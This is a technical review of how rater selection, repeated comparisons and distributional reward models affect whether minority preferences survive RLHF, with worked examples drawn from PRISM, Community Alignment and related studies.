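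In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) adapt the lottery with quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose members. Their "Hard Panel" trains only on the comparisons from one such panel. Their "Soft Panel" keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by the probability of selection. On average, the two weight raters the same way, since a rater with a 30% chance of selection appears in 30% of the possible panels. After testing both schemes on small Llama models against a 75-clause constitution written with a representative US panel, they concluded that making the raters representative of that public brings a model's behavior closer to its values. Both schemes draw on an existing dataset, so neither can add a group that the dataset lacks.

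Weighting raters by reliability can hurt a minority. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that estimate how closely each rater's choices follow a shared reward, then pick the raters and comparisons expected to be most informative. But if a rater consistently prefers the option that the shared reward ranks lower, their choices fit that reward worse than random choices would. If the reliability parameter can't be negative, its best-fitting value for that rater is zero, which removes their choices from the fit.

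None of these methods determines what $t$ should be. Matching the census gives a group its proportional share, which may still be too small for its preferences to prevail on pairs where raters disagree.

### Missed quotas and prolific raters

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to fill quotas. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers gave their vendor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the final sample was far from those targets. Raters over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. The instructions were in English, so all raters had to know some English, which may have kept out people with less education.

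The researchers recruited a second wave of raters from the underrepresented groups, then selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance the subsets by education. The subsets contain 2,215 people, so the selection left out nearly four in ten raters.

Some developers have too few raters for quotas to mean much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model project, used human labels from fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper.

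A balanced pool of raters can still produce an unbalanced dataset if some of them complete many more comparisons than others. The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, and the most active completed 249. Of the 115 people who contributed to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 28 supplied most of the comparisons. If a tenth of the raters each complete ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, that tenth has 53% of the weight in the pooled loss.

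A developer can give all raters equal influence by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made. In that example, this is equivalent to losing 42% of the comparisons, according to the effective sample size formula. The real loss is probably smaller, because one person's hundredth comparison usually adds less information about the population than a new person's first.

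### How the choice of raters affected different groups in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics for conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The UK and US samples each had a quota of at least 300 people and roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas by country so that each region had similar representation.

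They used the data to simulate a small group choosing one model for everybody. Four sampling schemes drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the representative US sample. Three others each drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over. Each group chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole sample, and how well it suited people who were not male, not white or under 45.

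For any target level of average welfare, a larger representative group seemed at least as likely as a smaller one to choose a model that reached it. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size did. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better models for the sample as a whole than representative groups did, but worse models for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average welfare would therefore have preferred the all-white group.

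No model suited most people. The most popular one in the US sample was the participant's top choice in 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually alongside three others.

Small samples were also unreliable. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, collective preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7b, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall.

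These results may arise because people in different groups judge the same response differently, or because they ask about different things and so favor models that are good at those topics. Kirk and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate the two causes, and that their samples are too small to be representative on traits they didn't measure. The UK results were similar. The experiment supports recruiting raters from all the affected groups, but because it concerns a choice among finished models, it doesn't show how much the mix of raters would affect a fitted reward.

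### Why one comparison per rater isn't enough

Let $L$ be a rater's utility for $a$ minus their utility for $b$, so $L$ is negative if they prefer $b$. The rater chooses $a$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa L)$, where $\kappa$, as before, sets how closely choices follow utility. If each rater makes one comparison, the developer can learn only the average of $\sigma(\kappa L)$ over the population. But which response has the higher average utility depends on the average of $L$. Because $\sigma$ is curved, raters can choose $a$ more often than $b$ even when $b$ has the higher average utility.

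The two invented populations below show this, with utility measured in units that make $\kappa$ equal to 1.

| Population | Chance that a rater picks $a$ | Average chance | Average utility lead of $a$ | Raters who make the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 55% for everyone | 55% | +0.20 | 50.5% |
| Divided | 68.5% for four in five, 1% for the rest | 55% | −0.30 | 65.1% |

If a million raters each made one comparison, both populations would produce the same 55–45 split, even though $a$ has the higher average utility in one and $b$ in the other. Having each rater compare the same pair again would distinguish the populations, because people in the divided one repeat their choices more often.

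Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can rank responses by average utility for every population if it sees only comparisons and not the hidden context behind them, even when the comparisons are unlimited. Their theorem assumes that people never choose against their preference. An 80–20 split therefore looks the same however strongly the 20% feel, even though either response could have the higher average utility.

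Asking such people again would reveal nothing more. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to raters whose chance of choosing a response varies smoothly with how much more utility it has than the alternative, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Repeated choices by these raters do show how strong their preferences are, provided the developer records who made each choice.

### A correction from two comparisons

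Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person. With $\kappa$ equal to 1 and $\bar L$ for the average of $L$, they start from the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(L)] \approx \sigma(\bar L) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar L)\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$$

Ordinary DPO in effect keeps only the first term. The second depends on how much one response's utility lead over the other varies from person to person. The researchers prove that no method that minimizes an average loss over the data, which is the standard approach, can reliably estimate this variance from anonymous comparisons.

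Linked comparisons make an estimate possible. Let $J_1$ be the probability that one person picks $a$ in both of two comparisons with $b$, and $J_2$ the probability that they pick $a$ and then $b$. Then $J_1 + J_2$ is the average chance of picking $a$, and $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of that chance between people. Dividing by the squared slope of $\sigma$ converts it into an approximate variance of utility leads:

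$$\mathrm{Var}(L) \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar L)^2}$$

The developer can train a model on linked comparisons of different pairs and use it to predict how a rater would judge the same pair a second time, so raters don't have to judge any pair twice.

The researchers tested the correction in a small simulation with three equally common types of user, not on a language model. Ordinary DPO favored a compromise response, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average utility. The corrected version came closer to the optimal policy when they made the correction stronger than the theory implies it should be.

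The approximation works best when utility leads are modest. In the divided population above, a fifth of the raters have a lead of −4.6, where $\sigma$ is almost flat, and the formula gives a variance of about 1.2 instead of the true 4.6. The correction moves the pooled lead from 0.20 to about 0.29, further from the true value of −0.30. So two comparisons per person can show that a minority exists without showing how strong its preferences are.

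### How many repeated comparisons are enough

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times each person must compare the same two options on the same task. They study the ranking of language models by average utility, but the argument also applies to responses. They prove that, given enough raters, it is enough for the number of repeats to grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options, and that no method can succeed with slower growth.

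The proof that they are enough uses a series. If a rater picks $a$ with probability $p$, then $\kappa L$ equals $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

The quantity $p^k$ is the chance that the rater picks $a$ in $k$ comparisons in a row. With $d$ comparisons per rater, the developer can estimate the first $d$ terms without bias and average them over raters. The error from leaving out the remaining terms shrinks exponentially with $d$, so a logarithmic number of comparisons per rater is enough.

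The other half of the result is that for any $d$, there are two populations with opposite average preferences whose raters produce the same pattern of results when each makes $d$ comparisons. Adding raters can't distinguish these populations, but collecting more comparisons from each rater can.

One of their methods turns each rater's results into a score. If $a$ wins $W$ of the $d$ comparisons, the score is

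$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

With five comparisons and $\kappa = 1$, a 3–2 result scores 0.33, a 4–1 result 1.08 and a 5–0 result 2.28. The 5–0 result counts almost seven times as much as the 3–2 result, compared with five times in a plain count of wins minus losses. A simpler method would estimate each rater's utility lead, cap it at the largest possible value and average the results. However, the cap biases the estimate, and this method can need a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

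A second comparison changes the size of the average score but never its sign. Since $p$ and $1-p$ sum to 1, $p^2 - (1-p)^2$ equals $p - (1-p)$, so the second term of the series is half the first. The ranking can reverse only when there are at least three comparisons.

Strong preferences require more comparisons per rater. In the divided population, these scores favor $a$ until each rater has made about 14 comparisons. Another of their methods calibrates the value of each possible result to the known $\kappa$ and the largest possible utility lead. Calibrated values can put $b$ ahead after three comparisons per rater, but they are noisier and so require more raters.

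Most raters don't need to make the maximum number of comparisons. A third method, called Russian roulette after an old technique for estimating infinite sums, draws a random, usually small number of comparisons for each rater. It gives extra weight to the later terms to make up for the raters who stopped early. In simulations with $\Delta$ between 0.06 and 0.002, it averaged 1 to 2.24 comparisons per rater.

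Existing data rarely meet these requirements. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset. That is fewer than three votes per user, and one user's votes can cover different tasks and models.

The theorem also assumes that $\kappa$ is known and the same for everyone, and that repeated choices are independent. But someone who sees the same pair twice in an hour may remember the first answer. A delay like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* helps, but makes each repeat slower to collect.

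### Responses that are too similar

Raters can only express a preference between the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model generates only secular answers, the comparisons contain no information about this difference.

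When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the predicted choice depends on each weight multiplied by the difference between the two responses on that feature. If both responses are equally religious, the weight on religiousness is multiplied by zero, so the rater's choice gives no information about that weight. If this is true of every pair, adding raters doesn't help. If the responses differ in religiousness in only one comparison in ten, the developer learns roughly as much about the weight from 10,000 comparisons as from 1,000 in which they always differ.

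To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, with four short responses to choose from. For most prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

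People in every country differed widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational, self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

That figure excludes every choice of the fourth response, a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so a typical model answer satisfied many of them. Including those choices shifts the results toward self-expression, but a substantial part of each country's population still prefers survival-oriented answers.

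Sampling more answers from the same model doesn't add much variety. On average, a set of four independently sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. The researchers suggest negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. When they did this by asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones.

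They then tested whether models could learn each value from PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o picked the response that best expressed the value, and the researchers trained Llama models on these choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that Llama-3.1-8B expressed the value better after fine-tuning and DPO than before.

| Value | Four samples from one model | PRISM's responses from 21 models | Negatively correlated responses from one model |
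|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Negatively correlated responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of two model sizes, four training methods and four values. The exception was teaching the smaller model survival values through examples in its prompt.

The experiment shows that a preference becomes learnable, but all the labels in each run expressed the same value, so it doesn't show whether the preference survives pooling with a majority that disagrees. More varied responses could also hurt a minority. If the comparisons never differ in religiousness, the pooled reward doesn't train the policy to be more or less religious. But if the developer adds varied responses and raters choose the secular answer 70% of the time, that answer's reward is 0.85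 higher than the alternative's, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy multiplies the odds of giving the secular answer by about 4,800.

Negatively correlated sampling also changes the Borda count, which depends on the responses in the comparison set. The better distortion guarantees require both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the reference policy, and negatively correlated sampling violates that condition. The method is safest when the developer also records who made each comparison and uses those records to treat the groups separately. Community Alignment allows this because it includes rater identities and has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts.

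### Splitting 12,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 12,000 comparisons between $a$ and $b$, with raters drawn from the divided population. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports costs of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, so the total would be $1,200 to $8,400. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in average utility that the design can reliably detect with unlimited raters, as a percentage of the largest difference one person can have. This assumes that even a rater with the strongest possible preference picks the response they like less 1% of the time.

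| Raters | Comparisons each | Standard error of $a$'s win rate | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.45 points | 20% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.52 points | 20% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.57 points | 8% |
| 2,400 | 5 | 0.67 points | about 4% |

Asking as many people as possible once each gives the best estimate of the pooled win rate, because two choices by one person are less informative about the population than one choice each by two people. But in this example, the pooled win rate from 12,000 raters making one comparison each puts $a$ ahead by 11 standard errors, although $b$ has the higher average utility. Calibrated scores from 4,000 raters making three comparisons each put $b$ ahead by about eight.

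Recruiting fewer raters also reduces the amount of training needed. Each rater for Community Alignment first had to complete ten training tasks. At that rate, collecting 12,000 comparisons would require 120,000 training tasks with 12,000 raters, but 24,000 with 2,400 raters.

Research on comparing AI systems to tell which is better also supports collecting many judgements on the same item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. Li and colleagues advise collecting one label on each of many prompts instead, but they were training a model, which has to generalize to new prompts.

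Calculating how many raters each item needs is harder when the same people rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. Treating one person's judgements as independent can therefore lead to budgeting for too few raters.

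The developer doesn't have to use the same design for everyone. In the divided population, 1,500 raters making three comparisons each would still put $b$ ahead by about five standard errors. That uses 4,500 comparisons and leaves 7,500 for other contested pairs or for groups with few raters in the pool.

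## Detecting disagreement with distributional preference learning

Repeated comparisons can show whether raters consistently disagree, but most preference datasets contain few repeats and often don't record who made each choice. Distributional preference learning is designed to detect disagreement from anonymous comparisons. It fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score, so a response that some people love and others hate should get a wide distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, alongside their proof that ordinary preference learning follows the Borda count.

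### Two kinds of score distribution

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each response a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, called its spread here. The model's prediction that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds an independent draw from $b$'s. For a comparison that $a$ wins, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

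where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Suppose $a$'s mean is 0.5 higher than $b$'s. If both spreads are 0.1, the fraction inside $\Phi$ is 3.5 and the predicted win rate of $a$ is 0.9998. If one spread is 2 instead, the fraction is 0.25 and the predicted win rate is 0.60. The means are the same, but draws from the wider distribution vary so much that $b$'s score is often higher than $a$'s.

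A close vote can therefore come from similar means or from a wide spread, and a single pair of responses can't show which. Telling them apart requires comparing the same response with several others. Suppose a good response beats a poor one 95% of the time, while a divisive response wins half its comparisons with each of them. If each response has a single score, these results can't all fit, because the divisive response would need the same score as both of the others, and those two would then tie. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that the good response beats the poor one only 79% of the time and the divisive one 66% of the time. If the good, divisive and poor responses instead have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a spread of 5 for the divisive one and 0.43 for the other two, the predictions are 95% and 54%.

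Estimating both a mean and a spread for each response takes a fair number of comparisons. Three responses to a prompt have three pairwise win rates, but their means and spreads leave four unknowns even after fixing the zero point and the scale. It takes at least four responses to have as many win rates as unknowns. Many datasets have only two per prompt, so the model has to learn about spread from similar responses to other prompts.

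The categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities over $n$ evenly spaced score levels $u_1 < \dots < u_n$. When $a$ beats $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is the higher level, 0 if $u_j$ is, and ½ if they are equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten levels from 0 to 1. This version can represent two camps directly. If a response has 80% of its probability on the top level and 20% on the bottom one, it beats a rival in the middle 80% of the time. A normal distribution has only one peak, which may lie at a score that hardly anyone would give.

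*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the categorical version further, using the probabilities a language model assigns to a set of ratings. It also shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the score distributions of all responses have the same single-peaked shape and differ only in location. The paper's models did well on reward model benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure how often a model picks the preferred response, which it can do well even if the spreads of its score distributions are wrong.

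### How much variation the responses explain

To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare how much the mean scores vary between responses with how wide the distributions are on average:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

This explained variance lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses, and low when much of the variation comes from hidden context, which can be noise as well as disagreement.

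Two models can predict the same win rates but have different values of $r^2$, so it is safest to compare values only between models of the same kind that were trained in the same way. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the means for one prompt leaves the predicted win rates unchanged but can change $r^2$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and spread by the same factor also leaves the win rates unchanged, but this does not affect $r^2$.

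Fang and colleagues also found that the learned means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that the spread partly duplicated the mean. They addressed this by labeling whether each response exceeds two quality thresholds. If 84% of a response's score distribution lies above the lower threshold and 50% above the upper one, its mean is at the upper threshold and its spread is the distance between the two. The labels weakened the correlation and improved accuracy on most of the benchmarks. However, they came from another reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, so they help set the scale but add no human opinions.

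### Two experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data. Each response was a number between 0 and 1. If the number was below 0.8, the response's utility equaled that number. Otherwise, its utility was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss.

The divisive responses have the highest average utility, since averaging twice a number with zero gives the number itself. But each one beats an ordinary response only half the time, so its Borda count equals that of an ordinary response between 0.35 and 0.45. Standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count. Distributional preference learning correctly gave the divisive responses wide distributions.

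The second experiment combined the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF without marking which criterion applied. At first this didn't hide the criterion, because the two sets contained different kinds of prompt and the models could infer it. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. (When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time.)

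| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unmarked | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both versions when the criteria were mixed. In the mean-and-variance version, the variance due to hidden context was about an eighth of the variance between responses for helpfulness alone, and nearly nine-tenths for mixed criteria. An isolated value means little, because the table shows an explained variance of 0.53 for mixed criteria in one version and for a single criterion in the other. To interpret a low value, a developer needs a baseline, such as a model trained on data where the raters are known to agree.

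This was a favorable test, because the two criteria often conflict and each supplied about half the labels. It doesn't show that the method would find a group of people who make up 5% of a pool.

### Scoring by a low quantile

A developer can also use the distributions to choose responses more cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the 0.01-quantile of each distribution, the score that 99% of the distribution lies above, instead of by the mean. For a normal distribution this is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$, so if two responses have the same mean, the one with the wider distribution ranks lower.

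They tested this on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, and measured how often each reward model preferred the unsafe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Prefers the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
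| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the categorical version, low-quantile scoring cut unsafe choices from 60 to 25 with no loss of helpfulness accuracy. The ordinary pooled reward led to 47 unsafe choices, so part of that gain only offsets the increase from switching to distributions. The drop from 47 to 25 is still large, but the mean-and-variance version improved less on the ordinary reward and lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The researchers tested only the reward models' rankings and did not train a policy on them.

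Fang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses. Choosing by lower quantiles led to responses that a separate reward model scored higher.

### Which minorities a low quantile protects

Low-quantile scoring gives more weight to any group that dislikes a response. In the unsafe pairs, the harmlessness labels acted like ratings from a group that strongly disliked some responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 10% of users find a response offensive, but the pooled reward still favors it. Scoring by the 0.01-quantile would reject that response if the model had learned the distribution correctly.

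The same rule works against a minority that wants something most people don't. In the college chatbot example, the answer about the Pell Grant has an average percentile of 44, compared with 60 for the one about campus visits. The grant answer falls even further behind under the rule, because the high-income 80% of students put it at the 30th percentile, which makes its 0.01-quantile 30. The low-income students' enthusiasm doesn't affect that quantile, and if the scores were modeled as a normal distribution, it would lower the quantile by increasing the spread.

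Scoring responses by a low quantile therefore helps people block responses more than obtain them. If 2% of raters object to any mention of contraception, a 0.01-quantile can rule out an answer that the other 98% need. A low quantile favors bland answers that everyone tolerates, and it gives the majority's dislikes the same protection as the minority's. At its extreme, it resembles the max-min rule, but it applies to each response separately and doesn't identify any group.

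The spread can't settle such cases because it doesn't show who disagrees or why. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples of disagreement in two datasets and found causes including preferred length, formatting, personal taste, and whether or how a model should refuse a request. A developer might reasonably ignore a dispute over bullet points but not one over refusals. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest reading the responses with the widest distributions before deciding what to do about them.

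### More raters, small minorities

A wide spread doesn't shrink to zero as the pool grows. If 60% of a population prefers $a$ to $b$, the win rate settles near 60% however many people vote. A model with almost no spread and a clear difference in means would predict a rate close to 100%, and this prediction fits worse as votes accumulate. Extra raters from the same population make the estimate of the spread more precise, so a larger pool helps reveal disagreement even though it doesn't give the minority more influence on the mean.

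However, small minorities produce little spread. On a yes-or-no question, the variance of raters' answers is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction who say yes, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) sets out. The variance is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 for 80–20 and about 0.01 for 99–1.

For scores, how strongly the minority dislikes a response also matters. Suppose a share $s$ of raters score a response $G$ points lower than everyone else. Its mean score is $sG$ below everyone else's score, and the standard deviation is $G\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. The table shows the effect if a mean-and-variance model learned both values exactly.

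| Share that dislikes the response | Spread | Fall in the mean | Fall in $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 $G$ | 0.01 $G$ | 0.24 $G$ |
| 5% | 0.22 $G$ | 0.05 $G$ | 0.56 $G$ |
| 20% | 0.40 $G$ | 0.20 $G$ | 1.13 $G$ |
| 50% | 0.50 $G$ | 0.50 $G$ | 1.66 $G$ |

Low-quantile scoring multiplies the influence of a 1% minority by 24 in this ideal case. In practice, the developer can learn little about $G$ from the comparisons once the minority always rejects the response. And if every rater makes a mistake one time in five, a 1% minority lowers a win rate only from 80% to 79.4%. Even if the developer knew the error rate exactly, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 18,000 votes on that pair.

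Models may also understate large disagreements. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models trained to predict the variance of people's ratings predicted higher variance for more contested items, but their predictions clustered in the middle, too low for the most contested items and rarely zero where everyone agreed.

The loss can also hide disagreement because it draws the scores of $a$ and $b$ independently, although the same rater judges both. Suppose low-income students value two answers about financial aid highly and other students care for neither, but everyone finds the first answer slightly clearer and chooses it. If both answers had a spread of 2 and their means were 0.5 apart, the model would predict that the first wins only 57% of the time. Fitting these choices therefore pushes the spreads down, and the model could miss how much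 students differ over financial aid. Comparing an aid answer with one on another topic would reveal the difference, but responses to the same prompt often share a topic.

### Disagreement or noise

A wide distribution doesn't prove that raters have different preferences. If a response is so technical that every rater guesses, it wins half its comparisons against both good and poor rivals, as a divisive response does. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count both cases as hidden context, but a developer who wants to protect a minority has to distinguish them.

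Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices on a pair can't do this. An even split could come from two firm camps, from people who each choose at random, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same raters again separates the first case from the others. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different raters disagree about a pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers, then

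$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their average choice, with a choice of $a$ counted as 1 and a choice of $b$ as −1. In an 80–20 pool, two different raters disagree 32% of the time. If the two camps are firm, no rater changes their answer, so the gap is 32 points and $\tau$ is 0.64. If every rater prefers $a$ but errs one time in five, they also disagree with themselves 32% of the time, and $\tau$ is zero.

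An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested both additions only on simulated data and caution that a high $\tau$ may mean that raters interpreted the instructions differently, rather than that they hold different values. Raters who remember their first answer would also make $\tau$ look too high.

Real raters can be very inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real preference, and that in another 14 the rater had made up a preference on the spot.

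They then studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency didn't simply cancel out.

That result could mean that filtering removes biased noise, or that it removes a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues did not repeat questions to measure inconsistency. They took the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as a type of crime, and divided it by the variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings. A rater who finds every prompt on a theme dangerous gets a low value, while one who finds half of them dangerous and half harmless gets a high value, even if they would give the same ratings again next week. Since the raters with high values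 were also more permissive, excluding them could remove a considered but less common opinion from the data.

The size of the effect also depends on using few raters. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Demographic traits, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering may not exclude a recognizable group. But a minority need not be a demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

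Repeating a few questions is a more direct check. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that a 5% rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch people who answer at random but not to measure how consistent everyone else is. With 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 68%, the standard error of a person's measured rate is about 10 percentage points. The repeats are more informative when averaged over many raters to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset is stable.

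### Predicting how opinion splits

Later methods predict how people divide on each pair of responses instead of a spread for each response. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) train several reward functions and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the total weight of the functions that rank $a$ higher equals the fraction of people who prefer $a$. If 80% of people prefer $a$, for example, functions with 80% of the weight should rank it higher. The calibration error is the squared difference between this weight and the fraction of people, averaged over pairs.

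A pooled reward can also predict an 80–20 split on one pair, but a policy strongly optimized for that reward almost always produces $a$. Halpern and colleagues instead train a separate policy for each reward function. A system can then show several answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. With random selection, the system gives the minority's answer at a rate roughly equal to the minority's share.

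The number of reward functions doesn't need to grow with the rater pool. If a developer could draw $k$ people at random and use their true rewards, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions would therefore keep the expected error at or below 0.01 for a population of any size. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard.

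In practice they add one function at a time, training each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four functions predicted how annotators split better than any single reward that predicts a 100–0 split on every pair could. That standard is easy to beat on pairs where annotators disagree. One of the datasets, PersonalLLM, used scores from other models in place of human annotators.

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a small minority is represented. If the set of reward functions omits a 5% minority and gets everything else right, the squared error is 0.0025 on contested pairs and zero elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. They present this as a safeguard against extreme views, but it could also exclude a small group with unusual needs.

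The functions may not correspond to real people either. If two questions both split 80–20, the same 20% of raters might dissent on both, or a separate 20% might dissent on each. Anonymous data fit both explanations, so one function may represent a combination of opinions that no rater holds. Matching functions to people requires rater identities and a method of assigning raters to groups.

Li and colleagues trained automated raters to predict such splits, and these models can learn from just one label per pair. The model predicts the probability $p$ that a rater will choose a given response, and its reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, where the label $y$ is 1 if the rater chose that response and 0 otherwise. If 80% of people prefer the response, always predicting 1 gives an average reward of 0.80, while predicting 0.8 gives 0.84, the highest possible average. Single labels therefore train the model to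 predict the split, whereas majority labels would train it to predict 1.

With Gemma-2-9B, this training reduced the mean squared error to 0.076, from 0.126 for the untrained model's stated confidence. Most of that reduction was possible without the training. Using one fitted number to rescale the probabilities that the untrained model assigned to its two possible answers gave an error of 0.084.

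Li and colleagues simulated the target splits, but they also tested the trained models on human judgements. Gemma agreed with the majority of three raters 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. That test measures how well a model predicts the majority, so it doesn't show whether the predicted size of a minority is right. Testing minority predictions would need many more labels per pair than the ten used for the simulated splits, since ten random raters include nobody from a 5% minority 60% of the time.

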